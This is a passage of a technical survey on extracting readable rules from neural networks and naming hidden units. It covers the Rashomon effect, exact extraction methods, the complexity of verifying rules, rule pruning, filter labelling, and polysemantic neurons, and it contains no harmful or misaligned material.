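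*How to train your model organism* (2026) isolates the extraction step by running the same extractor five times on the same network. The networks have known rules planted in them, and a language model writes the rule it infers from an interpretability tool's output. For a network with the one-condition rule "IF year ≤ 2010 THEN yes", all five runs recovered the rule and scored 1.00. For a network with a planted decision tree over fuel economy, interior and horsepower, the recovered rule and its accuracy changed from run to run.

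A language model is an unusual extractor, but methods that use decision trees as an intermediate step can also give different explanations for the same network, according to Hemker and colleagues. CGXplain selects rules by linear programming instead. It produces the same rule set every time, and Hemker and colleagues report sets more than 80% smaller than those of earlier methods. Repeatability removes the randomness, but the chosen set may not be the only good one.

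*CORTEX* (2025) compares six rule-based methods and finds that the tree-based ones have the highest fidelity. Among these, the paper's new method gives smaller rule sets but scores lower on robustness. Two of the six methods, REFNE and RxREN, produced rule sets that did not cover every input.

Statisticians call the general problem the Rashomon effect, a term that Leo Breiman introduced for the many different models that can fit the same data about equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss (their error score) is within a relative tolerance ε of the best one found:

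loss(model) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss found

For rule extraction, the loss can be the share of inputs on which the rules and the network disagree. If the best listing disagrees on 5% of inputs and ε is 0.1, every listing that disagrees on at most 5.5% belongs to the set. The radius rule and the area rule for circular nuclei would either both belong to the set or both fall outside it.

In rule extraction, many networks fit the same data, and many rule listings fit each network. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the variety of networks to choices in building the model, noise in the data, and randomness in training, such as the starting weights. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reviews evidence that equally good models can give conflicting predictions for the same person and often assign conflicting importance to the features. A rule extracted from one network may therefore describe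 that network and not the task.

Listing all the good rule sets would show which conditions they share. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), Mata and colleagues have done this for rule lists and Ciaperoni and colleagues for unordered rule sets. But *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that such methods scale poorly as the tolerance, the number of candidate rules and the permitted length increase. A precaution that takes less computation is to extract rules several times with different seeds, samples and methods, and give more weight to conditions that recur. *VAR* (2025) cites studies that do something similar for variable importance and warn against drawing conclusions from a single model.

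### Exact rules and what they cost

Some methods produce rules that match the network on every possible input. Lal and Mithal illustrate theirs with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each word below stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

```
neuron 1 = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
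neuron 2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)
ripe if neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 ≥ 0
```

For a big or medium red tomato, both neurons give 1, so the final sum is 1 and the answer is "ripe". For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both neurons give 0, so the final sum is −1. The extracted rules are "red AND big" and "red AND medium", and they agree with the network on all six possible tomatoes.

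The method extends to bigger networks because each ReLU neuron either outputs 0 or passes on its weighted sum. For inputs that switch on the same neurons, the network reduces to a single weighted sum. NN2Rules works forward through the layers to find combinations of feature values that fix which neurons are on, and keeps those for which the final sum gives the positive class.

Lal and Mithal applied this to networks with only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next. Fidelity was 1.000 on all four datasets, but the adult income network needed 12,802 rules, whereas memorising every distinct positive case in the training data would have taken only 1,793. Only 553 of the rules applied to anyone in the training data, so the rest describe how the network would treat kinds of people absent from that data. The list is long partly because the method adds features to a rule in a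 fixed order, which can split one broad rule into several narrow ones. A different order could give a different list, so even an exact list isn't unique.

The guarantee also applies only to categorical features, and Lal and Mithal sorted numerical ones into three bins before training. With continuous features, exact rules made of simple thresholds may not exist. Suppose a network gives class 1 whenever x + y is above 1, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its boundary is a diagonal line, which a person could describe in one short sentence. But clauses such as "x > 0.4 AND y > 0.5" have horizontal and vertical edges, so they can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. About five clauses are enough for 95% fidelity, but 99% takes about 25, 99.9% takes about 250, and no finite number gives 100%.

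Another approach is to build the network so that it can be translated exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses neurons that add up their inputs with weights of −1, 0 or 1, add a whole-number bias, and limit the result to the range 0 to 1. With two inputs, both weighted 1, a bias of −1 gives max(0, x + y − 1), and a bias of 0 gives min(1, x + y). These are AND and OR in Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true. For example, the AND of two half-true statements is 0. When the inputs are 0 or 1, both operations match their Boolean versions.

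Training has to push ordinary weights towards whole numbers, and this often goes badly. In experiments on six datasets, Leandro obtained only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial classification problem about robots:

NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)

Each term stands for one shape or colour, but the printed formula doesn't show which. The formula is 97.2% accurate, but that training method averaged 71.4% over ten runs on MONK-3. On the breast cancer data, none of the ten runs produced whole-number weights.

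Leandro attributes the formula's remaining errors to noisy labels, but another likely explanation is that the network learned only the first part of the rule that defines the class in MONK-3. That rule has two parts: either the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal, or the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword. The second part adds 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%, which is exactly the share that the formula gets wrong. The formula therefore seems to describe the network's answers exactly, but it doesn't show every step. The network computes the OR twice and joins the two copies with AND, which doesn't change the answer, so the repetition doesn't appear in the formula.

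Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, get exact rules by limiting the number of inputs to each part of the network. Every filter (a small group of neurons) receives at most nine yes/no inputs, so it has at most 2⁹ = 512 possible input patterns. A computer can try them all, write down the truth table and simplify it. Unlike a table built from examples, this one has no missing rows. The network then adds up the scores of the rules that hold, so the rule list works by voting.

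Benamira and colleagues' most accurate network for the adult income data had 288 rules and was 85.1% accurate, while a generalised linear model built from rules reached 85.2% with 16. They acknowledge that the simpler model offers the better trade-off, although it can't handle their largest datasets. Their optional shortening step merges filters with nearly identical outputs, which makes the rules inexact. Neither their method nor Leandro's can translate a network already trained in the ordinary way.

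### Checking a rule on every input

High fidelity on a sample doesn't show that a rule always holds. The rule "IF age > 60 THEN class B" is false if the network assigns class A to even one possible input with an age over 60. If the rules agree with the network on all of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. Exceptions may still exist, and they may be much more common among inputs from another source.

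Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, both for ReLU networks and for networks that use only Boolean values. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to verify, but confirming a rule means excluding every possible counterexample, and all known general methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A network with 30 yes/no inputs already has more than a billion possible cases.

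Part of Wurm's proof converts a logical formula with many variables into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 if and only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also let us quickly decide whether such formulas can be satisfied, and nobody has found a fast way to do that.

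Wurm also considers whole sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules at once, and exhaustive if it determines the output for every input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for threshold rules. Wurm proves that a finite set of such rules can completely fix the numerical output of a ReLU network only if that output is constant. The output of any other ReLU network changes gradually over some region, and Wurm shows how to alter it slightly there without breaking any rule. A finite list of rules therefore can't capture all the differences in such a network's scores, although this result doesn't apply to rules that predict only the class.

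These are worst-case results, so checking a particular small network can still be easy. But they rule out a fast method that works for every network, unless a very large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved quickly.

### Pruning rules

Researchers often shorten a long list of rules by deleting some of them. Alsowail and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the answers of a breast cancer network that was 94% accurate. The tree gave 14 rules with an accuracy of 89%. They first measured the effect of deleting each rule, each pair and each group of three, which took 469 trials. They also ranked the rules by Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. A rule's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added to the rules before it, taken over every possible order of the rules.

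Deleting rules one at a time and calculating their Shapley values can give different results for duplicate rules. Suppose two rules are identical, and either one is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1. Deleting one changes nothing because the other remains, so the deletion test gives both rules an importance of 0. The Shapley calculation gives each rule 0.5, because the rule added first gets the full credit of 1 and each rule comes first in half of the orders. Removing both rules because of the deletion test would lower the score to 0.

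On the breast cancer dataset, keeping only the four rules with the highest Shapley values raised accuracy from 89% to 92%. On a diabetes dataset, cutting 31 rules to eight in the same way raised accuracy from 72% to 73%, compared with 77% for the network. Alsowail and colleagues present the short lists as compact approximations of the networks, but they judge the pruning by accuracy and don't report the fidelity of the pruned lists. Given the accuracies, the fidelity of the four breast cancer rules could be anywhere from 86% to 98%. Alsowail and colleagues also call a rule "harmful" if deleting it improves accuracy, but such a rule might correctly describe a mistake that the network makes.

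The improvements are also small. The accuracies Alsowail and colleagues reported are consistent with a test set of 171 patients, 30% of the data. If that was the test set, deleting the three "harmful" breast cancer rules one at a time corrects the predictions for one, two and three patients. This match also suggests that they chose which rules to delete using the same patients on whom they reported the result.

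Lal and Mithal measured fidelity after pruning. They deleted the rules that applied to nobody in the training data, which shortened the list for nursery admissions from 280 rules to 242. The shorter list still agreed with the network on 98.5% of test cases. On the cases the network got wrong, agreement fell from 100% to 53.1%.

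## Naming hidden units by matching them to labelled concepts

The easiest way to get readable conditions is to name the units before training and hope that the names still fit afterwards, as Towell and Shavlik did with their DNA network. They first reported that the names had held up. Two years later, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they were more cautious, writing that the meanings of units are "usually" quite stable and citing a 1986 paper by Sutton which suggests that this may not be true in general.

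Towell and Shavlik also explain that if the rules built into a network lack a term the task needs, training changes an existing unit to fill that role. The unit keeps its old name, and the extracted rules are as easy to read as before. They thought a rule extractor should at least flag such cases for review. A unit can also keep its name after the network stops using it. Their DNA network had units for "conformation", the twist of the DNA helix, but learned to ignore them during training.

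For networks that start from random weights, researchers have to find the names after training.

### Matching a filter to annotated images

Naming is simple when there are only a few possible meanings. For example, *Logic of Hypotheses*, a 2025 paper on learning logical rules together with a network, uses a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, each standing for X, O or a blank cell. After training, the researchers check which symbol each of the network's three output units consistently responds to, and name the unit after that symbol.

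Hidden units are harder to name in a network that classifies photographs. They are grouped into filters (or kernels). Each filter applies the same small set of weights across the image and produces a map of activations, with one number per location. A single layer can have hundreds of filters, and nobody has a list of what they might stand for.

The usual substitute is a collection of images in which people have outlined objects and parts of objects. *Net2Vec* (2018) used one with outlines for 682 concepts. To label a filter, the researchers run the annotated images through the network and mark the locations where the filter's activation exceeds a threshold. They enlarge this coarse map to the size of the image, so that every pixel is either active or inactive, and compare it with the outlines of each concept using intersection over union, or IoU:

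IoU = (pixels both active and inside the outline) / (pixels active, inside the outline, or both)

The score is 1 if the active area and the concept coincide exactly, and 0 if they never overlap. The concept with the highest score becomes the filter's label.

Suppose a filter is active on 1,000 pixels across a small set of bedroom photographs, and the annotators have outlined four concepts:

| Concept | Pixels outlined | Of these, active | IoU | Share of the filter's activity inside the outline |
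|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 400 | 250 | 250/1,150 = 0.22 | 25% |
| Pillow | 150 | 120 | 120/1,030 = 0.12 | 12% |
| Wall | 3,000 | 400 | 400/3,600 = 0.11 | 40% |
| Lamp | 200 | 60 | 60/1,140 = 0.05 | 6% |

"Bed" scores highest by a wide margin, although three quarters of the filter's activity falls outside beds. More of the activity falls on walls than on beds, but "wall" scores badly because the filter is inactive over most of the wall area. The procedure also assigns the highest-scoring label whatever the filter responds to. If this filter detects soft horizontal edges and nobody has annotated those, the label will still be "bed". The share of activity that falls on the labelled concept is worth printing next to the label, since readers can't infer it from the label alone.

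### From numbered filters to named rules

The NeSyFOLD system extracts rules whose conditions test filters. Sawant and Krejčí show how the filter numbers in one of its rules are replaced with words. The IF part is initially "not 3(X), 54(X)", where X is an image and the comma means AND, so it requires filter 3 to be inactive and filter 54 to be active. NeSyFOLD then finds names for the filters by computing IoU against the outlines in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. If the best matches were "bed" for filter 3 and "bathtub" for filter 54, the clause would become "not bed(X), bathtub(X)". The rule's conclusion is "bathroom", so the labelled version would sound like common sense.

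However, the matching does not fully justify the named version of the rule. IoU measures where in an image the filter is active, whereas the condition in the rule is a single true-or-false value for the whole image. A filter with a quarter of its activity on beds could easily pass its threshold in a room without a bed.

In ERIC, an earlier system, people name the hidden units by looking at pictures. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of road scene and extracted rules from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. For the classes "desert road", "forest road" and "street", the rules used only 33 of these filters. The 25 rules had 127 conditions in total, about five per rule, and classified 90.3% of test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network.

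ERIC calls a filter active in an image when its total activation there exceeds its average over the training images. To name a filter, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images with the highest total activation. Filter 334 had pictures of crowds and filter 500 had pictures of desert with patches of grass. With these names, the rule "LW AND NOT SG" became:

```
IF Crowd AND NOT Grass   THEN street
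```

Townsend and colleagues point out that no person would conclude they were in a street from seeing people and no grass. That inference works for a network that has only had to choose between streets, forests and deserts.

The name "Grass" is less specific than the pictures it was based on, which showed grassy desert. "A crowd, and not a grassy desert" is a less surprising reason to answer "street" than "a crowd, and not grass". Ten pictures are also a small and unusual sample. If about half of 3,000 training images exceed the filter's average, the condition holds for about 1,500 images, but the person naming it has looked at only the ten most extreme.

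Negated conditions are even easier to misread. "NOT Grass" means that the filter's total activation is no higher than average, which can be true of an image with some grass. The rule "NOT TreeTrunk AND NOT TreeTops AND NOT TreesMisc AND Grass" predicts "desert", and it misclassified a photograph of a forest road with trees. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the photograph had too few trees to activate the filters.

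The same names produce stranger results in two of the printed rules that Townsend and colleagues don't translate. CK, NI and ID stand for three other filters:

```
IF NOT TreeTrunk AND CK AND NOT TreeTops AND NI AND NOT Grass   THEN forest
IF TreeTrunk AND NOT TreeTops AND ID AND Grass                  THEN desert
```

With these names, the rules treat the absence of trunks and tree tops as evidence for a forest, and the presence of trunks as evidence for a desert. The filters that have codes but no names may explain some of this, or the thresholds may, or the names may be poor. "Crowd AND NOT Grass" makes the names seem to work better than they do, so anyone who names filters should read the whole listing back with the names in place. That would also catch clerical errors. Rule 7 in the ERIC listing has five conditions and concludes "street", but the text translates it as "Grey AND TreeTops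 AND Animal" and concludes "forest".

Human naming has one advantage over IoU matching, since a person can say that no concept clearly fits. An automatic matcher limited to a fixed vocabulary picks the nearest one. Townsend and colleagues, for example, couldn't find a clear theme for filter 269. Its pictures were mostly forest scenes with something in the middle: cars in two, a lake in another, and planks of wood in a fourth. They called it "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might represent a regularity for which people have no word.

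Ngan and colleagues applied this kind of extraction to clinical images in a 2024 radiology study. The vocabulary problem is worse for specialised images, because a collection of annotated rooms and streets lacks labels for what a radiologist looks for. Specialists have to either annotate the images or name the filters themselves.

### Labels that are formulas

A single noun may be too crude a label, so some methods search for a combination of concepts, called a compositional explanation. In the bedroom example, "bed OR pillow" covers 550 outlined pixels, of which 370 are active, so its IoU is 370/1,180 = 0.31, well above the 0.22 for "bed" alone. Adding "OR lamp" raises the IoU slightly, to 0.33, even though the filter is inactive on 70% of the lamp pixels. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score, because the shorter ones remain available, so the score alone can't determine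 when to stop adding concepts.

Using formulas as labels also partly reverses the simplification of the rules. If each of five conditions in a clause has a label of the form "A OR B", writing the clause in DNF over the concepts takes 2⁵ = 32 clauses. Negating a label turns its OR into an AND, so "NOT (bed OR pillow)" requires both to be absent.

A more serious difficulty is the number of candidate labels. The 682 concepts in *Net2Vec* form 232,221 pairs, and each pair can be combined in four obvious ways (A OR B, A AND B, A AND NOT B, B AND NOT A), which makes about 930,000 labels for every filter. With so many, some will fit by luck. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of risk to a notorious 2009 demonstration in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in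 social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues review evidence that several families of interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This suggests testing filter labels by also labelling the filters of an untrained network with the same layout and comparing the scores. If the untrained network's scores are nearly as high, the labels probably reflect the images and the search more than anything the trained network has learned.

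### Testing labels on new images

If a unit's label is correct, new examples of the concept should activate the unit and other inputs mostly shouldn't. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has tested this for labels found by concept induction, which uses logical reasoning over a hierarchy of concepts taken from Wikipedia. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) applied the method to 64 neurons in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene.

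For each neuron, the system collects the images on which its activation reaches at least 80% of its maximum (the positives) and those on which it reaches at most 20% (the negatives). It then looks for a logical expression about the annotated objects that is true of the positives and false of the negatives. The score is the share of these images that the expression classifies correctly. It excludes images with activations between 20% and 80% of the maximum, although a threshold in a rule would have to put them on one side or the other.

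To test a label, Sen Sarma and colleagues use it as a search term, download up to 100 images from Google, and run them through the network. They consider the label confirmed if at least 80% of the images activate the neuron. Half of the labels, 32 of 64, passed. These are five of them:

| Neuron | Label | Images of the concept that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
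| 22 | Dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| 54 | Snowy mountain | 93% | 41% |
| 43 | Skyscraper | 100% | 67% |
| 23 | Fence | 99% | 78% |

(Sen Sarma and colleagues word the definition of the last column ambiguously. An earlier study of the same method defines it as the share of other images that activate the same neuron, which fits the numbers.)

The pass mark applies only to the third column, so a neuron that is active on nearly everything can pass. Suppose one photograph in ten contains a fence, and the rates in the table hold for ordinary photographs. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the "fence" neuron would be active on 99 of the 100 with fences and on about 700 of the 900 without. Only about 12% of the photographs that activate it would contain a fence. The same calculation gives 28% for "crosswalk", the best separated of the five.

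Sen Sarma and colleagues also tested whether each neuron's activations were higher on images of its labelled concept than on other images, and found a statistically significant difference for 29 of the 32 neurons. The three exceptions were one of the two neurons labelled "cars", one of the two labelled "field", and the one labelled "plant". But "fence" passed this test too, so a significant difference isn't enough to make a name safe to use in a rule.

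The published activations also suggest that the statistical test counted any activation above zero as active. Neuron 0, one of six labelled "snowy mountain", counts as active on 53% of the other images. Its median activation on those images is 0.23, compared with 5.99 on snowy mountains, so the threshold must be far below 80% of the maximum. For all 32 neurons, the median on other images is above zero when more than half of those images count as activating the neuron, and exactly zero when fewer than half do. A rule with a higher threshold on neuron 0 might match the label much better, although it would also miss some snowy mountains. Testing a label is informative about a condition in a rule only if both use the same threshold.

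A label can score highly on the images used to choose it and still fail on new ones. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), the earlier study, the label "dishcloth, saucepan" scored 0.995 out of 1 when the system chose it for a neuron. On new images, the neuron activated for 58% of those found using the label and 52% of the others. For a neuron labelled "river", the figures were 23% and 22%. Another neuron, labelled "display board, marker", activated for only 30% of the images found using its label, but 55% of the others.

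### Labels written by language models

Language models can write labels in free text instead of choosing them from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI made the first large attempt in 2023. According to Nick Cammarata, who started that project, it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The results for newer models and labelling tools are much better. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

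- Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- A model guessed the neuron's activation word by word from the description. Tigges and colleagues then switched the neuron off and put the guesses in its place. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
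- A model used the description to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A vague description can pass the first test more easily than the last two, because the first uses random text for comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American geography" would distinguish the passages that activate it from most random passages, even though it wrongly implies that the neuron also responds to Utah.

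Tigges and colleagues also found that they could describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones, and that the model depends more on the strong ones. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range. An extracted rule's threshold may lie elsewhere in that range. ERIC, for example, uses averages as thresholds, so many of the images that satisfy its conditions activate the filter only moderately, and a description based on the strongest examples may not apply to them.

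### Neurons with several meanings

Matching units to labelled concepts assumes that each unit has a meaning a label could capture. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that ERIC treats each filter as one concept, and that the true relationship may be many-to-many. The best-known counterexample is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

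If that is right, a condition on a neuron would often need a label like "cat face OR car front", and a rule that used the condition to predict "pet" would be wrong for car fronts. Labelling the neuron with the single concept that has the highest IoU would hide this problem, because the label would leave out the other concept.

One reply is to label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, and a rule can test a feature in the same way as a neuron. This approach has been popular since 2023, including in work on models that play Othello, but the features belong to the second network, which only approximates the first. Méloux and colleagues also list sparse autoencoders among the methods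 that give plausible results on random networks. Features with similar labels can also differ. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both become active when a model is asked "What is the color of grass?". The passages that activate them most strongly are similar and concern the colour green, and the features promote similar words, but features that match in this way can have different effects on the model's behaviour.

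The other reply, which gained support during 2026, is that neurons never mixed concepts as much as they seemed to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a language model give descriptions of its computation as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata made a stronger claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the case for superposition in image networks, and now considers it a misreading. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

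Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron extends from one concept to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. He also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one concept. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and whether that is a second meaning is partly a matter of taste. These weak responses matter for rules because, with a low threshold, the neuron would count as active for the other voyages too.

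Negated conditions are hard to name when a neuron's positive activations mean one thing and its negative activations another. "NOT above 0.37" then covers weak positive values, values near zero, and all the negative values that carry the other meaning. A single name is unlikely to fit that set, and "not" plus the name of the positive side certainly doesn't describe it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the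 neuron fires doesn't mention John.

This helps people understand the network, but it helps readers of rules less, because a condition in a rule tests whether a neuron is active and the reader needs to know what activates it. "Adds John" describes the neuron's effect, but no one could predict from it that a passage about password security satisfies the condition. The 1% figure also covers only two concepts at the same moment. A neuron that contributed one thing in one context and something unrelated in another would not affect the figure, but it would still need two names in a rule.

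We don't yet know how far the optimistic results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed about 286,000. This suggests that a clause with five well-named neurons could leave out most of what such a model uses. It isn't evidence against one meaning per neuron, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

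The evidence is weaker for the older image networks on which much of the work on named rules was done. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, give more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons do. Cammarata agrees that the last layer of the original InceptionV1 is hard to interpret, but he blames faults in its architecture and reports that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary modern improvements. ERIC's rules came from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network of the same generation as InceptionV1, so it would be unwise to assume that nine in ten of its filters have one main job.

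### How labelling errors combine in a clause

A label that is usually right can be good enough for a single neuron but still cause problems in a rule, because a clause is true only when all its conditions are. Suppose that whenever a condition holds, its name is true of the image with probability p. If an image satisfies a clause of k such conditions and the errors are independent, the probability that all k names are true of it is pᵏ.

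The errors may not be independent. If they all fall on the same images, the chance is p, as for a single name. If they never coincide, it is 1 − k(1 − p), or 0 where that is negative. For a clause with five conditions, the average length in ERIC's road listing, the results are:

| Each name is true | Errors never coincide | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 75% | 77% | 95% |
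| 90% of the time | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% of the time | 0% | 33% | 80% |

A clause made of names that are each 90% reliable could misdescribe up to half the images it applies to. The errors can also coincide, as when ERIC's rule misclassified a forest road as a desert. The sparse trees left all the tree filters inactive, so the three negated names were misleading together.

The calculation also works in the other direction, when a person predicts from a picture whether the clause applies. Sen Sarma and colleagues confirm a label when 80% of images of the concept activate the neuron. If five neurons each just met this standard and failed independently, all five would be active in only 33% of pictures that show all five concepts named in a clause. A person applying the rule to these pictures would usually predict wrongly, even though every label had passed its test.

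Clauses share filters, so a wrong name also affects every other clause that contains the filter. The filter named "Grass" appears in five of the six ERIC rules that Townsend and colleagues print. If "grassy desert" is the better name, the readings of all five need correcting. A wrong name doesn't affect fidelity, because the rules are evaluated using the filters' activations, not their names.

With annotated images, one can measure the error for a whole clause instead of estimating it from the parts. This takes two counts: how many of the images that satisfy the clause also fit its named version, meaning they contain everything it requires and nothing it excludes, and how many of the images that fit the named version also satisfy the clause. NeSyFOLD's labels already rely on such annotations.

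## Translating conditions into input features and words

Matching a hidden unit to labelled concepts can only find meanings that someone has already annotated. Another way to interpret a hidden-unit condition is to learn a readable formula that predicts from the input features whether the condition is true. If the formula uses only age and cholesterol, a reader can apply it to a patient's record without running the network.

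### Learning a formula for one condition

Geng and colleagues collect inputs on which a neuron's condition is true and inputs on which it is false. They then search a language of possible formulas for the one with the lowest cost:

cost(φ) = classification loss(φ) + λ × complexity(φ)

Here φ is a candidate formula. The loss measures how badly φ predicts the condition, the complexity could be the number of comparisons in φ, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter formula. Each comparison has the form f(x) > θ or f(x) ≤ θ, where f can be a single feature, a weighted sum of several, or a nonlinear function such as a polynomial. AND, OR and NOT combine the comparisons.

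Weighted sums can express conditions that ordinary threshold rules only approximate. For example, the single comparison "x + y > 1" describes the diagonal boundary that needed a staircase of threshold clauses. But even a short formula can be hard to interpret. Few doctors could say what kind of patient "0.8 × age − 1.3 × glucose > 4" describes. On their tabular datasets, Geng and colleagues used standard decision trees for this step because the trees are fast, so those results don't show how well the richer formulas work.

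They also fit each formula only to examples of the class for which they selected the neuron. This matters because a useful neuron is active on nearly all of those examples. Take the earlier neuron that fires on 90 of the class's 100 examples and on 30 of the other 300. Suppose that a formula with two comparisons mispredicts the neuron on 4% of inputs in both groups, and that each comparison adds 0.05 to the cost. Its rival is the formula "always true":

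| Formula | Cost on the class's 100 examples | Cost on all 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.70 + 0 = 0.70 |
| Two comparisons | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 |

The formula "always true" scores best on the class's own examples, although it mispredicts the neuron on 270 of the other 300. Lowering the penalty would remove this failure but not its cause. Because the formula is fitted only to examples of the class, it can accept inputs of other classes without fitting the data any worse, and a condition is in the rule largely to exclude those inputs. ECLAIRE avoids the problem by labelling every training example, whatever its class. Fitting within the class does answer the narrower question of what distinguishes the class members that activate the neuron from the few that don't.

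### Masking words in tweets

For text, the vocabulary is too large for Geng and colleagues to learn a formula, so they look for words whose removal changes a condition. Their network is DistilBERT, a compact six-layer language model already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The dataset has about 5,000 tweets.

The procedure replaces one word of a tweet with a mask symbol and runs the network again. If the masking has the required effect, the program records the word as a "ground", together with its position, as in "sad, at end". The required effect differs between descriptions of the procedure. In the formal definition, the condition itself must turn from true to false. In the account of the experiment, an active clause must turn false. In the appendix, a flip in any condition of the class's DNF is enough, which is much easier to satisfy. If masking an irrelevant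 word had a 2% chance of flipping each of 15 conditions independently, it would flip at least one of them 26% of the time.

The positions are also easy to misread. "At end" means the last fifth of a sentence, so it includes "the" in "She left without her coat and walked to the station". Other labels record whether the word comes before or after the subject or the main verb, and the program uses the first label that fits. It never tests whether the position matters by moving a word. In the last layer, "sad" is a ground for Sadness at the start, at the end, after the subject and after the verb, so the obvious simplification is that "sad" is a ground for Sadness anywhere in the sentence.

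The table gives the accuracy of the rules from each layer and the first three grounds for the highest-scoring Sadness clause. ("User" is probably a stand-in for an account name.)

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | First three grounds for Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | the (end), I (end), of (end) |
| 2 | 43.70% | I (start), I (before verb), user (start) |
| 3 | 62.84% | it (after verb), you (after verb), so (after subject) |
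| 4 | 66.92% | sad (end), in (after subject), sad (after verb) |
| 5 | 78.89% | sad (end), sad (after verb), depression (end) |
| 6 | 80.58% | sad (end), lost (after subject), depression (end) |

The network's accuracy is 80.59%. In a test set of fewer than 10,000 tweets, one tweet changes the accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points, so the rules from the last layer and the network almost certainly classified the same number of tweets correctly. But with these accuracies, fidelity could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

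Geng and colleagues think that words like "the" and "I" give the early layers cues about sentence structure. Early conditions may also be easy to disturb. First-layer neurons have an average purity of about 1.1, barely above the baseline of 1, so their activations for sad tweets and other tweets must overlap heavily. If many tweets lie close to the threshold, masking almost any common word could push some of them across it.

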